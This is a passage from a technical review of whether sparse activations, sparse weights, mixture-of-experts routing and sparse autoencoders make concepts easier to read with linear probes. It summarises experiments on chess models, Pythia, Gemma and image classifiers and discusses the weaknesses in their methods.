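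*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a similar trade-off in the brain. It compares two models of how neurons respond to colour, shape and their exclusive-or. In one, neurons respond to random mixtures of all three, which gives a high-dimensional code that discriminates well but generalises poorly. In the other, neurons have minimal selectivity, which gives a low-dimensional code that generalises well but discriminates poorly.

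Activation sparsity may not be the main reason that an expanded code helps. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* models the cerebellum, where a large layer of granule cells receives signals from a smaller set of fibres. Networks with few connections per cell (sparse weights) learned faster than densely connected ones. Activations were about equally sparse in both, so it was the sparse weights that made the difference.

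### When sparse activations should help

A sparse code is useful to a probe if related inputs activate many of the same units. Glorot and colleagues mention this requirement when they discuss how sparsity can also disentangle the factors behind the data. They argue that small changes in the input leave the set of active units roughly the same if the code is both sparse and robust to such changes. Sparsity alone does not provide this robustness, as the private units show.

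Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014) analysed this problem for stimuli that come in clusters, each made up of noisy versions of one central pattern. They found that random connections amplify the noise within a cluster, and that this amplification grows as the code becomes sparser. When the input layer has few dimensions, the codes for different stimuli also overlap more than they should, which limits the benefit of adding units. Connections that reflect the clusters reduce both problems, and highly sparse codes then make classification easier.

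Suppose a cluster's central pattern consists of 100 values, each +1 or −1, and a noisy version flips five of them. If a unit's weights equal the central pattern, its weighted sum is 95 − 5 = 90 for the noisy version. For an unrelated random pattern, the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 50 therefore keeps the unit active for noisy versions of its own cluster's pattern and inactive for nearly all unrelated ones. With the same noise, the units with random weights in the table stayed active only 54% of the time at the 1% level. A trained network might learn weights that match the clusters, so results for random layers may understate what sparsity can do.

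Enough units must also be active for the probe to average out their errors. In a random layer of 1,000 units with 1% active, an input activates about ten, and about five of those stay active for a noisy copy of the input. By chance, about 3% of noisy copies would keep two or fewer of the ten, which makes them hard to distinguish from inputs of a different colour, which keep one or two. With 100,000 units at the same sparsity, about 1,000 are active and this chance variation matters much less. *Synaptic Plasticity and Connectivity Requirements to Produce Stimulus-Pair Specific Responses* reports a similar failure in simulated networks of spiking neurons that had to recognise pairs of stimuli. As those networks became sparser, their active cells became more selective, but decisions became unreliable because downstream neurons received too little input to overcome background noise.

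Finally, the concept has to match the way the code groups inputs. Suppose a layer sorts chess positions into 1,000 groups, with one unit for each. If the groups follow the pattern of attack on the king, a probe for check needs to learn only which groups involve check, and new positions in those groups activate units for which it has already learned weights. If the groups follow the opening instead, most contain positions both with and without check. Every position in a group produces the same activation vector, so no probe can separate those with check from those without, however sparse the layer is.

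## Networks trained to have sparse activations

A layer's activation function strongly affects how sparse its activations are. Many language models use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that turns most negative inputs into small values rather than zero. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) counted the non-zero units in one layer of a network that reads chess games as text. For each character, about 4,091 of the layer's 4,096 units were non-zero with GELU, compared with about 166 (4%) with ReLU.

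### How few units a concept needs

Even if nearly every unit is non-zero, a given concept may depend on only a few of them. Gurnee and colleagues used their k-unit probes to look for more than 100 concepts in the feed-forward layers of seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They scored each probe with F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of inputs containing the concept that the probe flags:

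F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the early layers, they looked for units that respond to compound words such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. For each of 21 compounds, they found many single units that did this almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, the same units also responded to a wide variety of unrelated phrases, but the sum of three units' activations was much higher for "social security" than for nearly anything else. If each of three units responded to its own random 1% of word pairs, only about one pair in a million would activate all three.

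This format suits word pairs because exactly one pair can end at any position in a text. Since only one word-pair feature is active at a time, interference stays low even if the layer stores a huge number of pairs. A linear probe can therefore read such a feature well, although no single unit is dedicated to it.

In the middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found single units that track general context, such as whether a text is in French. One unit responds to the word "return" in code written in Go but not in other programming languages. These units make excellent one-unit probes, but the models do not always depend on them. Setting a French unit to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has over 40 times as many units.

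Larger models used fewer units per concept on average, but this varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest properties of text were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one unit for "all capitals" with separate units for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A one-unit probe would then do worse, but an ordinary linear probe could add the units together.

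A concept can also need several units because it combines several properties. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could represent with one unit each for living, female and soccer. If each unit outputs 0 or 1, a linear probe can detect the concept by adding the three outputs and checking whether the total is above 2.5. A probe may therefore score poorly with one unit and well with three even when the features are not in superposition.

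*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* tested sparse probes for snakes and textures on ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier trained on a tenth of the ImageNet photo collection. Halfway through fitting each probe, the experimenters set all but its k largest weights to zero and continued fitting the rest. Sparser probes were generally less accurate.

For snakes, the training images that most influenced the sparse probes' predictions nearly all had a honeycomb-like texture resembling scales. The few selected units may therefore have detected scales, which are a useful but incomplete sign of a snake. The result for textures is less precise because the validation set contained only 20 images, so each image accounted for five percentage points of accuracy. Both concepts were linearly decodable at the best layer but lacked a compact representation in single units.

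### Concentrated circuits and accurate probes

A concept might also be easier to decode if the computation behind it runs through a few strong steps. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, using two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They fitted linear probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness at each layer, then replaced the feed-forward layers with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate a layer's computation with sparse features. This let them draw a graph of the features that contribute to a probe's output.

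For each concept and layer, they summarised the graphs with 35 numbers, such as how unequally influence is distributed among the features. A model trained on these numbers predicted the probes' accuracy in Gemma-2-2B with a rank correlation of 0.91 and an r² of 0.84. Predicting each layer's average accuracy across concepts gave a rank correlation of only 0.08. For toxicity, the layers with accurate probes had graphs with more concentrated influence, stronger individual features and stronger connections. The pattern was weaker for truthfulness and in Llama-3.2-1B.

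This correlation is partly circular, because the graph traces what contributes to the probe's direction. A probe that has found no clear direction will tend to have a diffuse graph, so diffuse graphs may be a result of poor probes rather than a cause. The test also held out individual layers rather than entire concepts. In later layers, the graphs of adjacent layers shared about 90% of their features, so the predictor could have learned much about a held-out layer from its neighbours. Holding out all the layers of one concept would be a harder test.

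Palit and colleagues tested the causal role of individual features. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, they removed the features that appeared in the toxicity probe's graph but not in the graph for the model's next word. The probe's average output fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted word never changed. Removing the features found only in the next word's graph changed the word every time but left the probe's average output at 101.8. These interventions identify what drives the probe's output, but testing whether more concentrated computation would make a network's concepts easier to decode requires training networks differently.

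### What each method does to a layer

Suppose that four units have weighted sums of 3, 1, 0.5 and −2. The table shows what several common methods do to them.

| Method | Output |
|---|---|
| ReLU alone | (3, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty on activations | (2.25, 0.25, 0, 0) |
| Top-k with k = 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| SoLU | (2.45, 0.11, 0.03, −0.01) |
| Routing to an expert that contains units 1 and 2 | (3, 1, 0, 0) |

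An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of the activations to the training objective, so the network learns to keep them small. The row in the table assumes that changing an activation reduces performance by half the square of the change, and that the penalty adds 0.75 per unit of activation. Each activation then shrinks by 0.75, or to zero if it was smaller than that. In a real network, the loss in performance depends on how much later layers use each unit.

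Top-k keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to zero, a rule that goes back to Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013). It fixes the number of active units exactly, but it also makes each unit's output depend on the other units' activations. With k = 1, for example, a unit whose weighted sum is 0.5 outputs 0.5 if all the other sums are smaller and 0 if any is larger.

SoLU, the softmax linear unit, makes the competition gradual. Each weighted sum xᵢ becomes

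xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …).

SoLU multiplies each unit's weighted sum by a fraction. The fractions add up to 1, and the largest sum gets a disproportionately large one. SoLU produces no exact zeros, so weak information can survive. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over four units, with weighted sums of (1, 1, 1, 1). SoLU turns this into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the network then rescales the vector to its previous length, the next layer receives (1, 1, 1, 1) again. A researcher who looks only for strongly active units could miss this feature, but a linear probe could still read it. When another feature dominates, SoLU does suppress the weaker one. It turns (4, 1, 1, 1) into about (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04), and rescaling does not change the proportions.

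In a mixture-of-experts network, a router chooses which groups of units, called experts, to run for each input. Units in the other experts count as zero. With eight experts of 2,048 units each and two running at a time, the layer has 16,384 units, of which at most a quarter are active. Routing is popular mainly because it allows a much larger network with little extra computation per input.

Weight sparsity works less directly. Each unit can combine only a few inputs, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many units.

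The activation methods can also remove information. In this example, the penalty, top-k and routing would all erase a concept carried by unit 3 alone. Training can prevent this by making the unit stronger when the training task depends on it, but it does not protect a concept that matters little for the task, even if a researcher wants to probe for that concept.

### Penalties and more readable units

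In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) trained four image classifiers on a small subset of ImageNet, each with and without a penalty on the activations of the last hidden layer. They collected the 50 images that activated each unit most and used DINOv2, a separate image model, to measure how similar those images were to one another.

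The table gives scores for three measures. Clarity is higher when the images a unit responds to resemble one another. Polysemanticity is higher when those images fall into dissimilar groups, and redundancy is higher when different units respond to similar images. The score before each arrow is without the penalty, and the score after it is with the penalty.

| Network | Clarity (%) | Polysemanticity (%) | Redundancy (%) |
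|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 45.0 → 60.2 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 84.4 → 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.7 → 56.4 | 89.3 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 70.7 |
| VGG-13 | 41.8 → 52.1 | 83.3 → 83.2 | 81.6 → 52.9 |
| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 35.6 → 48.0 | 84.8 → 71.8 | 79.1 → 82.8 |

Clarity rose in every network. Polysemanticity fell substantially in two and barely changed in the others, and redundancy fell in three. In user studies by Dreyer and colleagues, people's judgements agreed fairly well with these measures, so people can probably see the improvement in clarity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also raised VGG-13's clarity, about half as much as sparsity did, but redundancy rose.

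Dreyer and colleagues use an unusual penalty that adds up the absolute activations, as an ordinary L1 penalty does, but then divides by the number of non-zero units. For the activations (4, 1, 0), the penalty is 5/2 = 2.5. Switching off the second unit makes the vector sparser but raises the penalty to 4. Training can still push every active unit towards zero if the gradient calculation treats the number of active units as fixed, as standard software would. However, the results table gives neither the share of units that remained active nor the networks' classification accuracy, which makes the results harder to interpret.

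All three measures concern single units. A unit with clear images helps someone who inspects the network unit by unit, but it might respond to flamingo feathers when the researcher wants to probe for stripes. Even the measure of polysemanticity covers only a unit's strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues warn that strong examples can be misleading. They describe a unit that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings.

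### A chess test of sparse designs

Chess allows a more direct comparison because properties of the board can be labelled exactly. Yang and colleagues trained eight-layer language models on the text of 16 million games and tested the hidden units of the sixth layer. Their main measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the single unit that best predicts each property of the board, averaged over all properties. A second measure, reconstruction, is how well the board can be recovered from the units together.

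MoE-X modifies a mixture-of-experts network by using ReLU in the experts and sending each input to the experts likely to have the fewest active units. Routing is meant to avoid computing every expert's activations, so the router instead estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each expert's weighted sums from its weights and the input. If the sums follow a normal distribution, the expected number of positive ones among D units is D × Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The correlation between these estimates and the actual numbers was stronger than 0.95.

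Yang and colleagues gave all models the same number of active parameters per input. Loss is the error in predicting the next character, so lower is better, while higher is better for the other two measures.

| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Switch | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.214 | 0.323 | 0.426 |
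| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Monet, horizontal version | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, vertical version | 0.212 | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Dense, GEGLU | 0.209 | 0.255 | 0.394 |

MoE-X had the highest scores for coverage and reconstruction, without an increase in loss. Switch, a standard mixture-of-experts design, came second. SoLU was designed to make units easier to interpret, but it did worse than ordinary GELU on every measure. Monet, which divides its layers into a very large number of small experts for the same purpose, also scored lower than the GELU network. Yang and colleagues suspect that the way Monet chooses experts prevents them from working independently, but the comparison does not test this explanation.

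The results do not isolate the effect of sparsity. The dense layers have 4,096 units, while Switch and MoE-X have 16,384, counting inactive experts. Coverage uses the best unit for each property, so a layer with four times as many units has more chances to contain a good match. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, an advantage the dense models did not have.

Width alone can greatly affect coverage. In an earlier experiment, Yang and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers of a dense network to 8,192 units and reached a coverage of 0.53, higher than MoE-X did in the main comparison. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but this result makes it hard to attribute the expert models' advantage to routing alone.

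Comparing GELU with ReLU in otherwise identical networks is a better test of activation sparsity. In the dense network, switching to ReLU lowered coverage from 0.356 to 0.312. With eight experts and standard routing, it lowered coverage slightly, from 0.424 to 0.418, but raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. In the expert models, ReLU reduced the active share of all 16,384 units from about a quarter to 1%. This large increase in sparsity evidently made the board easier to recover from the units together, but it did not make individual units better classifiers.

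These figures fit poorly with another experiment in the same paper, in which ReLU or top-k usually increased coverage, especially in larger models. The sparsest setting was not always best. Yang and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but left it out because it was hard to tune and did not effectively reduce the number of active units. The effect of sparsity seems to depend on the method and the size of the network.

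On ordinary English text, the small version of MoE-X had slightly higher perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the corresponding Switch model (19.42 compared with 18.36). The medium version had slightly lower perplexity (14.78 compared with 15.43). To measure how readable the units were, Yang and colleagues had a language model describe them in words and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. This again does not directly test the detection of concepts chosen in advance.

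### Sparse routing in large language models

Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), cited in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026), reported that superposition in toy networks decreases as routing becomes sparser. Herbst, Wermter and Lee looked for the same trend in 12 existing language models. They fitted probes that read between 1 and 64 units, using 58 concepts concerning parts of speech, mathematical typesetting, computer code and ordinary text.

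The dataset for each concept started with 5,000 tokens (words or word pieces), half of them positive examples. A probe of an expert used only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. Probes were fitted in every layer and every expert, and the reported results are from the best ones. One unit in the best expert was often nearly enough for a top score, while dense models needed more units. The advantage of the expert models was largest for one-unit probes and shrank as the probes used more units.

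Herbst and colleagues attribute this to sparse routing. As evidence, they note that OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has seven times as many. They also found better one-unit scores in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts for each token, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%.

However, choosing the best expert could produce much of this pattern by itself. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, 128 in each of 48 layers. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000, with 78 of those left for testing. Suppose the best unit in every expert and every dense layer has a true accuracy of 80%, errors are independent, and the same test tokens are used for both choosing and scoring. The table shows roughly how high the top accuracy would then be by luck.

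| Model | Places to choose from | Test tokens in each | Highest accuracy by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model with 32 layers | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Real errors are not independent, so the actual effect could be much smaller. But it is in the same direction as the reported trend, and choosing the expert on a separate set of tokens would remove it.

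Routing can also change the share of positive examples. If a router sends 900 positive and 100 negative examples to one expert, a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts "yes" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95. On a balanced set, its F1 would be 0.67. The method description does not mention rebalancing the tokens after routing. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, and they deliberately measure only what the expert represents within the tokens it receives. This test is easier than detecting a concept in all inputs, and less useful to a researcher who wants to do that.

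Entire experts may nevertheless be meaningful. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts from the texts each one affected most. One expert closes brackets in mathematical typesetting. The researchers then wrote new prompts for 30 experts in OLMoE. On its own prompts, each expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select it in 80% of cases. A concept could therefore be visible in which expert the router selects, as well as in the units inside that expert.

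### Sparse weights and smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues measured how many connections a network needs for a task, rather than what its units represent. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, keeping a smaller share as training went on. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

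The circuit for each task was the smallest one found that still performed well when the rest of the model was frozen at its average values. When sparse and dense models had the same overall prediction error, the sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, which confirms that the model relied on it.

Some parts of these circuits are almost ready-made linear probes. In the circuit for closing strings, one unit is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so the second unit's sign alone identifies the type of mark on these prompts. Gao and colleagues checked whether units kept the same meaning across the training text and found that only some did.

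A readable unit can also represent something slightly different from the concept a researcher has in mind. In the circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, one part of the network averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The network uses this average to measure depth, but the average also falls as the text gets longer. With two opening brackets, it might be 0.2 after 10 tokens and 0.05 after 40. A linear probe for depth that uses only this signal could work on short lists and fail on long ones. The network itself fails in the same way, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict which longer lists it would get wrong. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness.

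For a network of a given size, making the weights sparser worsened its predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but networks with sparse weights are very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and they doubt that networks trained this way will ever match the most capable models.

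*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, the follow-up study of single weights, compares sparse models with dense ones. It examines a weight-sparse model of computer code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the smallest Pythia model. Far more of the non-zero weights had a clear individual meaning in the sparse models than in the dense ones.

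### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments trains the same unrestricted linear probe, for the same concepts, on both a dense and a sparse version of one network. Herbst and colleagues come closest in method, but they compare different models on different tokens, and their probes use at most 64 units. Yang and colleagues have a better matched pair in their GELU and ReLU networks, with exact labels for the board, but they report no scores for a probe that can weight all the units freely.

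Single-unit scores set a lower limit on how well a linear probe can do. If one unit predicts a property with an F1 of 0.8, a linear probe can do at least as well by reading that unit and ignoring the rest. A low single-unit score doesn't set an upper limit, because an accurate probe may need hundreds of units. Linear probes on the dense chess model could therefore be nearly perfect despite its coverage of 0.356. If they are, sparse training can improve them very little.

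Sparse training is more likely to help probes with an L1 penalty, such as those in the AlphaZero studies, because several sparse designs seem to concentrate concepts in fewer units. A penalised probe for check might do better on a sparse chess network only because the same information is held in fewer units. Fitting unpenalised probes to the sparse network and a dense one would show whether check had also become more linearly decodable.

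## Sparse codes computed from a trained network's activations

Imposing sparsity during training requires retraining the network, which few researchers can do with a large language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a sparse code from one layer's activations without changing the network. Researchers can then fit one probe to the raw activations and another to the code for the same concept, and compare the probes.

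### From an activation vector to a sparse code

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, describe two common designs. In both, an encoder first computes a score for each SAE unit from the activation vector h:

s = W(h − c) + b.

Each score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A sparsity rule then turns most of the scores into zeros, which gives the code a. A ReLU SAE sets every negative score to zero, while a top-k SAE also sets all but the k largest to zero. Finally, a decoder multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's direction in a learned dictionary D and adds up the results:

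ĥ = aD + e.

The vectors b, c and e are constants that the SAE learns along with W and D. Training uses a large number of activation vectors and no concept labels. A top-k SAE minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖², and a ReLU SAE minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …),

where λ sets the price of activity. An SAE usually has far more units than the layer it reads. Those in the probing studies below mostly have between 16,000 and a million units, of which about 100 to 400 are active for a given token.

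In the compressed sensing example, three feature directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and linear probes of the plane cannot recover the three strengths, even when only one feature is active at a time. Suppose an SAE has three units, each with one of these directions in both its encoder and its dictionary. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, the scores are (2, −1, −1). The ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0), and the decoder restores h exactly. With this sparsity rule, a linear probe can recover each strength by reading a single unit, but only while the features are sparse. If the first two features are both present at strength 2, the scores are (1, 1, −2), and the code gives each of the two half its true strength.

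### What to expect from a probe on the code

An SAE computes its code from h, so the code cannot contain information about a concept that h lacks. If the SAE reconstructed h perfectly, a linear probe on the code could exactly reproduce any raw probe w · h by weighting each unit by the dot product of w with that unit's direction. With unlimited labels, a linear probe on all the units could therefore do at least as well as one on the raw activations.

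Real reconstructions are imperfect, and the training objective doesn't depend on which concepts the error contains. If a concept accounts for 0.1% of the variation in h, an SAE can drop it with only 0.1% more error, even if a raw probe reads the concept perfectly. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error linear probes can tolerate by rounding the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely. Performance on image classification and segmentation hardly fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep most of its accuracy. However, rounding errors are probably spread fairly evenly, while an SAE may lose one concept entirely and keep another intact.

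A single ReLU unit is in effect a linear probe of the layer it reads, so if it detects a concept, the concept was already linearly decodable from that layer. The same holds for a JumpReLU unit, which outputs its score only if the score exceeds a learned threshold. A top-k unit can be an exception, because its output also depends on which other units have higher scores.

Several units together can detect concepts that no linear probe of the raw activations can. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial two-dimensional data in which one cluster was surrounded by others, so any flat boundary that included it also included some of its neighbours. The best single ReLU unit had an F1 of 0.405. Requiring seven units to be active at once raised this to 0.887, because each unit excluded different neighbours. If the units' outputs were 0 or 1, a linear probe could apply the same test by adding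 them up, as with "living female soccer player". Clusters in a layer with thousands of dimensions are much less likely to be surrounded like this, so the benefit may be rare in practice.

The most plausible advantage of a sparse code is that a probe trained on it might need fewer labels. Suppose one of 16,384 SAE units is active exactly when a concept is present, and each of the others is active in 1% of inputs, regardless of the concept. With five positive and five negative examples, the chance that a given irrelevant unit matches all ten labels is about one in ten billion, so ten labels are almost certainly enough to identify the right unit. They constrain a probe on the raw activations much less, because a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions can separate almost any ten points however they are labelled. This argument assumes the SAE has a unit for the concept.

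### A probe on many units

The largest direct comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), tested whether this advantage appears in practice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether one sentence follows from another. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, and took the last token's activation vector at layer 20, where raw probes worked best. They computed the sparse codes with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models.

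For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the 16 or 128 SAE units whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those units. They compared this with five methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

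Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They selected the method with the best validation AUC and then recorded its test AUC, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test result would favour SAEs. They did this first with the raw methods alone and then with the SAE probes added. For noisy labels and changed inputs, where validation data would be misleading, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

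| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly lower average with SAE probes added |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half the training labels corrupted | No meaningful gain |
| Changed inputs | 8 datasets, some with translated test texts | Logistic regression usually better |

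With ample data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. Average test performance fell slightly because the method that does best on validation data can do worse on test data. With scarce data and class imbalance, SAE probes had the best validation scores on up to 40 datasets but did not improve the average. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with logistic regression alone, the SAE probes had a lower average in every condition.

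The way the units were chosen may have hurt the smallest probes' performance. A unit with large activations can show a bigger average difference between classes than a weaker unit that separates them more cleanly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) point out this weakness in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, and add that in Kantamneni and colleagues' own tests, correcting for it helped probes with fewer than 32 units but was unnecessary for larger ones. This weakness therefore cannot explain why the 128-unit probes did not win.

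Probes did better on SAEs with more active units and improved as k rose, while the total number of units hardly mattered. These results also give little support to the idea that a sparser code is easier to probe. Probe scores rose slightly across eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

An earlier test at Anthropic had favoured SAE probes slightly. Bricken and colleagues (2024) used one dataset and let each probe draw on every token in the text, by taking the highest value that each SAE unit reached anywhere in it. They treated the raw activations in the same way, which suits them badly, because a single raw unit seldom has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger raw probe that computes

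Σₜ αₜ(hₜ · v),

where hₜ is the activation vector at token t and v is an ordinary probe. The weights αₜ add up to 1, and a second learned vector determines which tokens get the most weight.

How often SAE probes beat raw probes depended heavily on the baseline. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe read only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could read every token. When both kinds could use either the last token or every token, SAE probes won on 8.7%.

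Tyagi and Heimersheim examined a more extreme shortage, with between one and ten positive examples but plenty of negative ones. A developer who has caught a model being dishonest only a few times could face this situation. They trained 13 kinds of probe to detect spam emails in Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the spam task, adding up to 1,750 negative examples instead of keeping the classes balanced raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045. In the honesty task, the gain was 0.055 with 340 negative examples. These averages combine different types of probe, so they are evidence for the value of extra negative examples rather than of sparse codes.

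Tyagi and Heimersheim's SAE probes selected 1,024 of 16,384 units for spam detection. A wider SAE with fewer active units did worse, as in the larger comparison. In the sparse code's favour, SAE probes kept improving with 10 or 20 spam emails written by a language model for each real one, while the gains of linear probes on raw activations tapered off. A probe limited to selected units may be less prone to learning the style that synthetic examples tend to share.

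Neither comparison gave a probe all the units of a large SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study that did, by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), in which SAE probes beat probes on raw activations on safety-related datasets. But the SAE probes used activations from many tokens and the raw probes from only one, and this kind of mismatch had inflated the win rate before. A linear probe on a large selection of SAE units can detect many concepts, but the evidence gives no general reason to prefer it to a raw probe, even when labels are scarce or noisy.

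Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even a perfect code of the network's own features might give probes only a small advantage. They suggest testing this in networks trained on board games, where researchers know more about which features to expect.

### One unit as a detector

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested single units on concepts that should suit them. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models from a public list of descriptions of Gemma Scope units, which a language model had written from texts that activate each unit. Another language model then wrote passages that expressed each concept. There were 144 labelled passages for training and about 72 for testing. The test passages included hard negatives that used a related word in another sense, such as a passage about a savings bank for the concept of river banks.

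| Detector | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, raw activations | 0.942 |
| Linear probe, raw activations | 0.940 |
| Best SAE unit, chosen with the labels | 0.917 |
| Classifier that counts words | 0.914 |
| SAE unit chosen by its description | 0.695 |

The difference of means, the simplest kind of linear probe, scored as well as the trained probe. Its weights are the average activation vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. The best SAE unit ranked about 8% of pairs wrongly, compared with 6% for the raw probes. The order of the methods hardly changed when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative passages, so that only about 1% of the examples were positive.

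The units chosen by description seem to have done poorly mostly because of the descriptions, since choosing units with labels raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. In one example from Kantamneni and colleagues, a unit detected places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The word counter's high score suggests that vocabulary alone was often enough to identify the concept in the test passages, which is a reason for caution about all the results. Concepts that depend less on particular words might show larger differences between the methods.

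A single SAE unit did have an advantage when the labels were wrong. CoLA is a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one unit was active on many clearly ungrammatical sentences labelled "grammatical". They asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority verdict differed from CoLA's label on a quarter of them. On these disputed sentences, the unit agreed with the majority far more often than logistic regression trained on CoLA's labels did. This makes sense, because the SAE was trained without the labels and so could not learn their errors. However, all the methods were about equally accurate on the full set, and the logistic regression also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

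SAE units seem more specialised than raw ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared how each unit's activations were distributed across the classes of a dataset. Its separability score is 0 if a unit's distributions are identical for all classes and 1 if they do not overlap. The table shows the average score over all units in Gemma-2-2B and in two of its SAEs.

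| Dataset | Raw units | SAE, 16,000 units | SAE, 65,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

Part of this increase may come from the scoring rule, which gives a unit the maximum score if it is active for only one class. A unit that is active on a single sports article would count as perfectly separable, even though it misses every other sports article. Wide SAEs have many rarely active units, so this could raise their averages. But SAE units also had a practical benefit when Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one class from the model's computation. They measured how much further accuracy or confidence fell for that class than for the others. This gap was larger for SAE units than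 for raw ones in 38 of 40 comparisons when they weakened unit activations selectively, but in only 19 of 40 when they switched whole units off.

A concept can become easier to detect from single units without becoming easier to detect with a linear probe, because rotating the activations can change how well single units separate the concept but does not affect how well a linear probe can. For a concept chosen in advance, labels can be used to find a single SAE unit that detects it well, but a linear probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels is usually slightly better. An SAE is more useful to a researcher who has no concept in mind and wants to see what the network might represent.

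### Concepts split over several units

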